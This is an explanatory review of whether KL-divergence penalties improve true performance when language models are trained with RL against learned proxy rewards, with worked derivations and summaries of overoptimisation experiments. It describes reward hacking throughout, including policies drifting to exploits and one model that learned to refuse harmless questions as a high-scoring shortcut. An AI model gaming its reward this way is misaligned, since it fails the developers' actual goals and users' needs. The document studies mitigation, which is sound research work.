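# Do divergence constraints raise true performance when rewards are learned proxies?

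## What is a divergence constraint, and when does it count as raising true performance?

A divergence constraint is a limit or penalty on how far training can move a language model from its starting point. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs, receives a numerical score for each one, and shifts towards the outputs that score well. The constraint keeps the model from reaching the highest score it could. In most training runs, though, the score only approximates what the developer wants, and past some point a higher score can go with a worse model. A constraint that keeps the model short of that point may produce a better model, in which case even a developer who cared only about performance would want it.

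### Rewards and proxies

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. This distribution is the policy, and training changes it. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the starting model, which has often already been trained on human demonstrations.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the problem in terms that fit most current work. The developer wants to raise a true reward that nobody has access to during training. Training therefore raises a proxy reward, in the hope that the true reward rises too.

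The classic proxy is a reward model. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one, and a neural network learns to give the preferred output the higher score. Some runs instead use a judge model, a second language model prompted with the marking criteria. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic, usually pass-or-fail check, such as matching a final answer against the known one or running unit tests on code. Verifiable rewards are proxies too. Ackermann and colleagues note that rule-based rewards in mathematics often include a separate term for formatting the answer correctly, which a policy can earn without getting the mathematics right.

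A learned proxy is reliable only near the data it learned from. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on human comparisons of summaries. They acknowledged that these models have limited capacity and learn from few comparisons, drawn from a fairly narrow range of summaries. An exploit is an output with a high proxy reward but a low true value. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls.

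### Measuring the distance

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the log-ratio of policy probability to reference probability:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $y$ is an output. We omit the prompt to keep the notation short. With natural logarithms, the divergence is in nats.

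Suppose a prompt has two possible outputs, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. If training had not changed the policy, the divergence would be zero. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, although practitioners talk about it as one.

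Because the average runs over the policy's own outputs, the divergence rises much less when the policy stops producing outputs the reference policy produces than when it starts producing outputs the reference policy hardly ever produces. Dropping B altogether gives a divergence of only 0.69 nats, while raising an output's probability from one in a thousand under the reference policy to one half gives about 2.8 nats.

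Training code estimates the divergence from samples, because outputs are long strings of tokens and summing over all possible outputs is infeasible. It samples outputs from the policy, looks up the probability that each of the two models assigns to the sampled tokens, and adds up the differences in log-probability, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the divergence for best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as log n − (n − 1)/n. That is about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 outputs and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

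### The penalty and its target

The standard objective subtracts the divergence, multiplied by a penalty strength β, from the expected proxy reward $r$:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At β = 0 there is no constraint, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the constraint: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

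A little algebra puts the same objective in another form. Moving everything inside one expectation and taking out −β gives

$$\begin{aligned}J(\pi)&=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]\\&=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]\\&=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})+\beta\log Z\end{aligned}$$

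where

$$\pi^{*}(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

and $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z$ does not depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the objective is at its highest exactly when the policy equals $\pi^{*}$. This distribution is the tilted target: take the reference policy, multiply each output's probability by exp(proxy reward / β), and rescale.

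The two-output case can be used to check this. Let the proxy reward be 1 for A and 0 for B, and let β be 0.455. The tilt multiplies the odds of A by 9, which turns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.9 and 0.1, the trained policy from above. Its penalised score is 0.9 − 0.455 × 0.37, or about 0.73. Always choosing A scores about 0.68, and keeping the reference policy scores 0.5.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the tilted target as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On this reading, the penalty is part of the goal of training rather than a restriction added to it. Either way, "penalty" and "target-matching" describe the same constraint. A hard limit on divergence is a constraint of the same kind. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language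 Models from Human Preferences*, adjusted β during some runs so that the divergence settled at a chosen value, 6 nats for one task and 10 for another.

The equivalence is exact only in theory. Ziegler and colleagues compared their policies with an estimate of the optimum and found a significant gap after two million training samples, which longer training largely closed. A network may also be unable to represent the tilted target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β can then push training towards a policy that repeats a few valid outputs, which is nearly the opposite of what people expect from a KL penalty. Training code also often computes something other than the penalty in the formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examines four common ways of implementing the penalty and finds that only one gives an unbiased gradient of the formula's divergence.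 When a training report mentions "a KL penalty", it is therefore worth checking which implementation was used.

The penalty predates chatbots. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used it in *Sequence Tutor* to fine-tune generators of melodies and molecules, reasoning that hand-written rewards often cannot be fully trusted. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied it to open-ended conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) used it on a pre-trained language model that continued stories and summarised articles, and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used it for summaries with larger models and better data.

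### The claim under test

The claim is that, with a learned proxy, some β above zero gives a higher true reward than β = 0.

Korbak and colleagues write that "almost always some reward needs to be sacrificed" to stay close to the starting model. This applies to the reward in the objective, which is the proxy, because adding a constraint can't raise its maximum. The word "tax" should mean a loss of true reward that a developer accepts for the sake of something else, such as safety or predictability, so it doesn't apply to a constraint that lowers the proxy reward but raises the true reward.

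An invented example shows that this can happen. A prompt has three possible replies: a weak one, a good one and an exploit. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The true reward is 1 for the good reply and 0 for the other two. The formula above gives the tilted target at each penalty strength.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Probability of the exploit | Proxy reward | True reward |
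|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 2.31 | 0.58 | 1.56 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 4.61 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The proxy reward increases with each row down the table, but the true reward is highest at a β of about 0.49. Tightening the constraint raises the true reward when β is below that value and lowers it when β is above.

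The result depends heavily on the exploit. Without it, the true reward keeps rising as β falls to 0, so any penalty only lowers the true reward. If the exploit is as common under the reference policy as the weak reply, no amount of training against this proxy helps. The claim is therefore about how real proxies fail, which algebra cannot settle. It is also about learned proxies in particular. Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* that, with verifiable rewards, many recipes for reasoning models have dropped the penalty.

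### Better than what?

Whether a constraint "raises" true reward depends on what it is compared with. The reasonable comparisons are an unconstrained run carried to its end, an unconstrained run stopped at its best point, and the best alternative method available. Each is at least as hard to beat as the one before, because a run's best point is at least as good as its end, and stopping early is itself one of the alternative methods. A penalty that beats only the finished run may be of little use.

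When the proxy is learned, the finished run is easy to outperform. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers with different penalty strengths against an early version of their reward model, then asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but as optimisation increased further, people liked them less and less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

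However, some of the penalty's advantage over a finished unconstrained run may have nothing to do with a faulty proxy. Korbak and colleagues point out that the unconstrained optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, and would do so even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Repeating the best output loses nothing if true reward means average quality per output, but it loses a lot if the developer also wants variety, in which case preserving variety counts as a benefit of the penalty.

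A run stopped at its best point is a much harder baseline to beat. In a controlled experiment, Gao and colleagues measured true reward with a gold score, which came from a large reward model standing in for human judges. When they varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen divergence.

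Stopping a run once it reaches a chosen divergence is itself a divergence constraint. A tie between early stopping and a penalty term is therefore evidence against any special advantage of the penalty, but not against limiting divergence. Finding the best stopping point requires measuring true reward, or something close to it, during the run, and choosing a good β requires the same kind of measurement.

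The hardest comparison is with the best alternative method, partly because new alternatives keep appearing. An older one is to correct the proxy during training. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human judgements of the current policy's outputs and retrained the reward model on them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a bad proxy without improving the proxy, and recommends correcting the reward itself. Ackermann and colleagues steer training away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where they argue exploits tend to occur, and report better results than with a KL penalty for reward models, rule-based rewards and judge models. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) keeps a constraint but applies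 it only to the policy's distribution over positively rewarded outputs, and reports higher performance on mathematics datasets than a standard penalty of similar strength.

These comparisons deserve somewhat less weight because the people who ran them were proposing a rival method and also chose the settings for the KL baseline. They are still the most relevant to a developer's choice, since developers have options besides a KL penalty and no protection at all.

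## Why can a limit on divergence raise the true score under a learned reward?

A limit on divergence can raise the true reward only if training would otherwise lead to overoptimisation. Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimisation with human judges in 2020, but human judgements were too expensive to follow it from start to finish. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a gold score instead, and most later work on overoptimisation builds on their experiment.

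### The founding experiment

The gold score came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project on training models to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Since the gold model could easily score any answer, the researchers could optimise against a proxy for as long as they liked and track the gold score throughout.

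They optimised with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged, and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes them in small steps. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters from the GPT-3 family, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. β was zero in every PPO run except those in one experiment on the penalty itself.

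With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado stirring up sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores on single questions are noisy, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. The pothole answer's score also illustrates that the gold score is itself a model's estimate. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want.

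### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and measure the gold score relative to that model, so that it is zero at d = 0. Then

$$\text{gold}_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad \text{gold}_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficient a sets how quickly optimisation pays off at first, and b sets how quickly overoptimisation eats into the gain. Both depend on the method and on the proxy. (Gao and colleagues call the second coefficient β, but it has nothing to do with penalty strength.)

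The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula still predicted the gold score well. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. A fit to low divergences extrapolated to higher ones, but the researchers had already seen the whole curve when they chose the formula. The formula also cannot be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite, though a version with a finite slope there extrapolated substantially worse.

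Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at d = a/2b. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1. The gain falls to zero when the bracketed term in each formula does, at d = a/b for best-of-n and log d = a/b for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
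| d at the peak | a/2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/4b | b · e^(a/b − 1) |
| d at which all the gain is lost | a/b | e^(a/b) |
| KL divergence there, as a multiple of its value at the peak | 4 | e², about 7.4 |

The last row follows from how d changes between the peak and the zero, since the KL divergence is d squared. Over that range, d doubles for best-of-n and grows by a factor of e for reinforcement learning. These factors do not depend on a or b.

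Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 0.4 in reinforcement learning. The gold score then peaks at about 1.8, where log d = 1.5 and the divergence is about 20 nats. It falls back to its starting value by about 148 nats, and beyond that the policy is worse than the initial model. A limit that stopped the policy at 20 nats rather than 148 would therefore raise the gold score, while a limit of 2 nats would stop it well before the peak and give up some of the possible gain.

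The top of the curve is fairly flat. A reinforcement learning run that stops at x times the peak's value of d keeps a fraction x(1 − log x) of the peak gain, whatever a and b are. Stopping at half the ideal KL divergence keeps 95% of the gain, and running to twice the ideal keeps 92%. The matching figures for best-of-n are 91% and 83%. A developer therefore does not need to hit the optimum precisely, and setting the limit at half the ideal loses less of the gain than setting it at twice the ideal.

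The position of the peak, however, depends heavily on the proxy. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same value of a fit proxies of every size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the illustration, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises its height by a quarter. The best limit is therefore looser for a better reward model, and a developer who keeps an old limit after improving the proxy may get a lower true score than a looser limit would give.

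A limit in nats doesn't carry over between methods either. PPO used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, and more before overoptimisation set in. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can diverge in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the true score, while a small, targeted change can do a lot of damage. Policy size mattered less than they expected, since the true scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

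### Why noise is not enough

Many kinds of error in a proxy never make the true score fall, so imperfect proxies and optimisation that finds their imperfections are not enough to explain the fall.

For the tilted target there is an exact rule. Write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty, and let v(y) and r(y) be the true and proxy rewards of an output. As λ grows, each output becomes more or less likely according to whether its proxy reward is above or below the policy's current average:

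$$\frac{d\pi_\lambda(y)}{d\lambda}=\pi_\lambda(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\mathbb{E}[r]\bigr)$$

Multiplying by the true reward and summing over outputs gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[v]=\mathrm{Cov}(v,r)$$

where the covariance is taken over the outputs the policy produces at that λ. Loosening the constraint helps for as long as the better outputs, among those the policy now produces, tend to get the higher scores. Once that covariance turns negative, tightening helps. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive the same condition for soft best-of-n, a variant that picks among n outputs at random but favours those with higher proxy scores.

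Now suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and that the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected true reward of an output then rises linearly with its proxy reward. The slope is the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the variances of the true reward and the noise. If these variances are equal, an increase in proxy reward raises the true reward by half as much on average. The proxy therefore overstates the improvement, but a higher proxy reward still always means a higher expected true reward.

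For the tilted target with both variances equal to 1, the KL divergence is λ², so d = λ. The true reward is then d and the proxy reward is 2d. Both are straight lines in d, as in Gao and colleagues' formulas when b = 0. A penalty on divergence can then only lower the true reward, however noisy the proxy is.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives another example of a harmless error, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is perfect, so more optimisation is always better. Proxy error alone therefore does not imply that an intermediate amount of optimisation is best. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds an intermediate optimum for soft best-of-n by balancing two terms in an upper bound, one for reward gained and one for proxy error, but the true reward need not be highest at that setting.

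In one proof in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the proxy score of each output is its expected true reward given the comparison data. For any policy that chooses outputs using only those data, the expected true reward then equals the expected proxy reward, so raising one raises the other. This holds even when data are scarce, because the proxy's estimate for an unfamiliar output stays near the average. Computing such a proxy requires a correct prior over rewards, which nobody has for natural language, and ordinary reward models don't compute it. But the result shows that optimizing a proxy learned from scarce data lowers the true reward only if the proxy is also overconfident about outputs unlike those it learned from.

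The true score therefore falls only if the outputs with the highest proxy scores are worse on average than those with somewhat lower proxy scores. Noise with much heavier tails than the true reward can cause this, since the very highest scores then come almost entirely from the noise. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to a different cause. They trained their proxies on the starting model's answers, and optimisation moved the policy away from those answers. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

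Gao and colleagues expected this but did not test it separately. Khalaf and colleagues tested a similar idea by constructing the error themselves. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the proxy equal to the true reward everywhere except among the top-scoring responses, where higher proxy scores went with lower true ones. As n grew, the true reward of best-of-n rose and then fell. When the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, a well-chosen softer selection rule still beat plain best-of-n by about 10% from around n = 50. So errors confined to the top scores are enough to produce the whole pattern, although the experiment can't show that real reward models fail this way.

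### A model with three outcomes

The example with the weak reply, the good reply and the exploit had this kind of error. If we make the exploit rarer and let its score vary, we can derive a formula for the best β. The true reward is again the share of good outputs.

| Output | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.899 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
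| Exploit | 0.001 | 1 + Δ | 0 |

Δ is the margin by which an exploit outscores a good output. Under the tilted target, the share of good outputs is

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{\lambda}}{0.899+0.1\,e^{\lambda}+0.001\,e^{\lambda(1+\Delta)}}=\frac{0.1}{0.899\,e^{-\lambda}+0.1+0.001\,e^{\lambda\Delta}}$$

The first term in the right-hand denominator comes from ordinary outputs and shrinks as λ grows. The last comes from exploits and grows. Their sum is smallest, and the share of good outputs largest, at

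$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\beta}=\frac{\ln\bigl(0.899/(0.001\,\Delta)\bigr)}{1+\Delta}$$

With Δ = 1 this gives λ = 3.40, or a β of about 0.29. The policy then produces good outputs 62.5% of the time, up from 10% before training.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Good outputs | Exploits | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 44% | 3% | 0.50 |
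| 0.29 | 1.83 | 62.5% | 19% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 4.17 | 39% | 58% | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | 6.86 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 2.00 |

The peak comes exactly where the average proxy reward reaches 1, the score of a good output. By the covariance rule, good outputs become more common as long as they score above the policy's average. Exploits raise that average, and once it passes 1, training makes good outputs less common. As β approaches zero, their share falls to zero.

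At the optimum, almost a fifth of the outputs are exploits. The best penalty is weak enough to allow them because weakening it to that point also removes many ordinary outputs. Without exploits, the same β would give 77% good outputs. The best β would be larger for a developer to whom exploits are harmful rather than merely worthless.

In the model, the benefit comes from the reference policy, which produces good outputs a hundred times as often as exploits. The proxy can't be used to identify exploits as bad because it ranks them above good outputs. A divergence penalty counteracts this ranking by penalizing the trained policy for favoring outputs that are rare under the reference policy. If exploits were ten times rarer, the best β would be about 0.22 and 84% of outputs would be good. If they were ten times more common, the best β would be about 0.45 and only 35% would be good.

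A divergence limit therefore works against exploits that the starting model rarely produces, but does little about flaws that are already common in its answers. Length is an obvious concern, since any model can write slightly longer answers without straying far from its usual behaviour. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found evidence of this. At every model size, an answer's length alone better predicted how training changed its probability when the divergence limit was tighter. A tight limit apparently still allows the simplest shortcuts while preventing more complex changes, including good ones.

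### Is there only one peak?

If the true reward has a single peak, one can find a good β by loosening the constraint step by step, checking quality on held-out prompts, and stopping when it drops. If there can be several peaks, this procedure may stop before reaching the highest one.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem about best-of-n, the tilted target and similar methods, in which more optimisation shifts probability steadily towards higher proxy scores. According to the theorem, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. Although the paper refers to the "inevitability" of reward hacking, its theorem allows proxies for which the true reward has no peak.

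The theorem is too broad as it stands, and a counterexample takes one line of arithmetic. Rank all outputs by proxy score. Let the true reward be 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles and between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 for the rest. The chance that the best of n outputs has a true reward of 1 is

$$0.9^n-0.5^n+0.999^n-0.99^n$$

This is 0.41 at n = 1 and rises to a first peak of 0.63 at n = 3. It then drops to 0.27 at n = 26, climbs to a higher peak of 0.70 at n = 255, and falls towards zero after that.

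The proof relies on the classical result that if a fixed function changes sign only once, its average under such a family of distributions changes sign at most once. But the function in Khalaf and colleagues' argument contains a factor that changes with the amount of optimisation, so it is not fixed.

A narrower version does hold. If the average true reward at each proxy score rises and then falls as the score increases, then true reward has at most one peak as optimisation increases, under both best-of-n and the tilted target. This is because averaging under either method cannot make true reward cross a given level more often than the curve of average true reward against proxy score does. The three-outcome model meets the rise-and-fall condition, since the average true reward at its three proxy levels is 0, 1 and 0. The counterexample does not, because its good outputs occupy two separate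 bands of proxy score.

Whether real reward models meet the condition is an empirical question. A reward model might have one weakness that shows up at moderately high scores and rank outputs well again at higher scores. Averaging over prompts can also produce several peaks, even if each prompt's curve has only one, because those peaks can be in different places. The smooth averages that Gao and colleagues found are encouraging on this point, but they come from one family of models and one kind of task. A developer therefore has reason to try a few settings beyond the first drop in quality before choosing β.

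### What later experiments have confirmed

The rise and fall also occurs in direct preference optimisation and two related methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues used these methods to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven penalty strengths, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. Win rates generally rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With loose constraints, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. However, the largest model showed little or no overoptimisation under one of the three methods, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which also kept the divergence lower at the same penalty strength.

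A more recent example uses a larger policy and reward models trained on human preferences. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score kept rising on both, but scores on outside benchmarks fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling quality and from 58.9 to 54.8 for creative writing. Part of each drop may be chance, since the peak is the best of several checkpoints, but the policy's outputs also suggest a decline. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The training loss already included a KL term, so having one does not by itself prevent the decline.

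The exact shape of the curve is less certain than its general form. Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted their win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but that a quadratic in d, the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. This matters for the algebra above because both formulas predict a peak but give different rates of decline beyond it. We can't tell from these data which is right.

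Aouad and colleagues show how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The same pattern held when they reweighted sampled responses to imitate the tilted target, and when a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the case for the square root rests partly on their theory. Under either fit, returns to more data diminish steeply. The theory also implies that the useful divergence budget grows with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about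 2.3 extra nats. The researchers selected among existing outputs and trained no policy, so it is unclear whether that figure carries over to reinforcement learning.

The size of the reward model also matters. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that write out a judgement in words instead of just giving a number. Policies trained with larger reward models had higher gold scores, even when the reward model was already bigger than the policy. Accuracy on familiar data did not by itself predict how good the resulting policy would be. Reward models that reasoned before judging did better in static tests but usually lost that advantage once a policy was training against them. This fits the view that the damage comes from errors on unfamiliar outputs, which ordinary accuracy tests don't measure.

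Retraining the reward model on fresh outputs targets those errors directly. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of covering a fixed distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same from round to round and the distances add up, the final gold score is b·d·log k higher than with a single round, so each further round adds less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that Wolf and colleagues later found that repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation in practice, but that the gains shrank with each round.

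The most direct evidence that a stronger penalty can produce a better model comes from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). In its PPO runs, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, as the three-outcome model predicts when β starts too small. But lowering the ceiling on the reward had a similar effect, so the improvement may come more from limiting how far the policy optimizes the proxy than from the KL penalty in particular.

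## Does the penalty do more than stopping early?

The rise and fall of the gold score shows that a policy can be optimised too much against a proxy, but not that a penalty is the right remedy. A developer could instead leave β at zero and end the run when quality peaks. If the best policy from that run is as good as the best penalised policy, the penalty is no improvement on stopping early.

### Runs carried to the end

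The best evidence that a penalty beats a finished unconstrained run comes from human ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports ratings of answers from InstructGPT models trained with different values of the penalty weight β. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. Removing the penalty hurt ratings even though these runs also mixed ordinary pre-training text into the training objective, which itself discourages the model from drifting.

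*SuperHF* (2023) includes a finer sweep of β, scored by a test reward instead of by people. At the end of training, the average score was about −2.85 for values of β from 0 to 0.05. It rose to −1.85 at β = 0.2, then fell to between −2.07 and −2.21 for larger values. However, the researchers attribute the poor scores at low β to unstable training. They also kept all the other settings from their best run, which probably favours values close to the β those settings were tuned for.

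The same work describes an exploit that appeared when its own training method was run without a penalty. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, the model replied that the question violated community standards and the conversation could not continue. It gave almost the same reply to nearly every question designed to provoke harmful output.

A moderate penalty therefore beats an unconstrained run trained to the end. But part of the gain may come from steadier training, which would help even with a perfect reward.

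### Runs stopped at their best point

In one idealised case, stopping early is equivalent to adding a penalty. As λ = 1/β grows, each output's probability under the tilted target changes at a relative rate equal to its proxy reward minus the policy's average. An unpenalised run follows the same rule in this case, with λ as training time, so it passes through every tilted target in turn. Stopping it at time λ gives exactly the policy that a penalty of β = 1/λ would have given.

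Ordinary gradient ascent takes a different path. Suppose the model gives each output its own adjustable score and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Gradient ascent then changes each score at the rate π(y)(r(y) − E[r]). Because of the extra factor π(y), the score of an output that the policy produces once in a thousand attempts changes very slowly, even if its proxy reward is high. In the three-outcome model with Δ = 1, stopping early does much better than the penalty. The share of good outputs rises above 99.9% before the exploit takes over, while the best penalty reaches only 62.5%.

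Real language models don't behave like this either, because all outputs share the same weights. Training that makes long, confident answers more likely also makes long, confident exploits more likely, even if the policy has never produced one. An unpenalised run can also drift in ways that add divergence without improving anything. Stopping early could do better than a penalty, worse, or about the same, depending on how the network learns.

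Gao and colleagues found that the penalty and early stopping did equally well when they compared runs with different penalties, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At the same divergence, a penalised policy had a higher proxy score than an unpenalised one, as theory predicts, since the tilted target has the highest proxy score possible at its divergence. But the penalised policy's gold score was not measurably higher. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier in training. Because it also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, the researchers left it out of their other experiments.

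Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs were still constrained, because PPO discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version of itself, which also slows its drift from the starting model. Their experiment therefore tests the effect of adding a KL penalty to PPO's existing constraint. They observed that this indirect constraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they could not explain why. They also used mostly default PPO settings, and other settings might have produced a difference between the penalised and unpenalised runs.

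Ackermann and colleagues reached a different result on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes with a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model, labelled the preference pairs used to train the reward models. It also judged the finished policies by comparing their answers on test prompts with reference answers. The researchers stopped every run early, based on its win rate on the training data, and tuned the strength of each form of regularisation.

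| Win rate on AlpacaFarm | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The second and third rows compare early stopping alone with early stopping plus a penalty. The penalty adds 4.1, 5.9 and 8.6 percentage points. If it only stopped training earlier along the same path, it should add nothing to early stopping. For the smallest model, the unpenalised run did no better than the starting model even when stopped early, while the penalised run produced a better policy.

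Several details weaken the result. The researchers tried five values of β for each of the two smaller models, and picking the best of five gives the penalty some advantage from luck alone. Luck can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is largest for the 3B model, where they tried only two values. Scores also varied a lot when they repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5B model, including the starting model and the reward model: the penalised policies scored 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%. They give no unpenalised scores for the other two repetitions, so it is unclear how stable the 5.9-point gap is. The "true reward" is based on GPT-4.1 Nano's judgments, so any flaw in those judgments affects both the training labels and the final scores.

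A difference between the two experiments could explain the conflict. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update for each batch of samples, so PPO's limit on large updates had no effect. The explicit penalty may have restrained the policy in their runs, as PPO's limit did in Gao and colleagues' runs.

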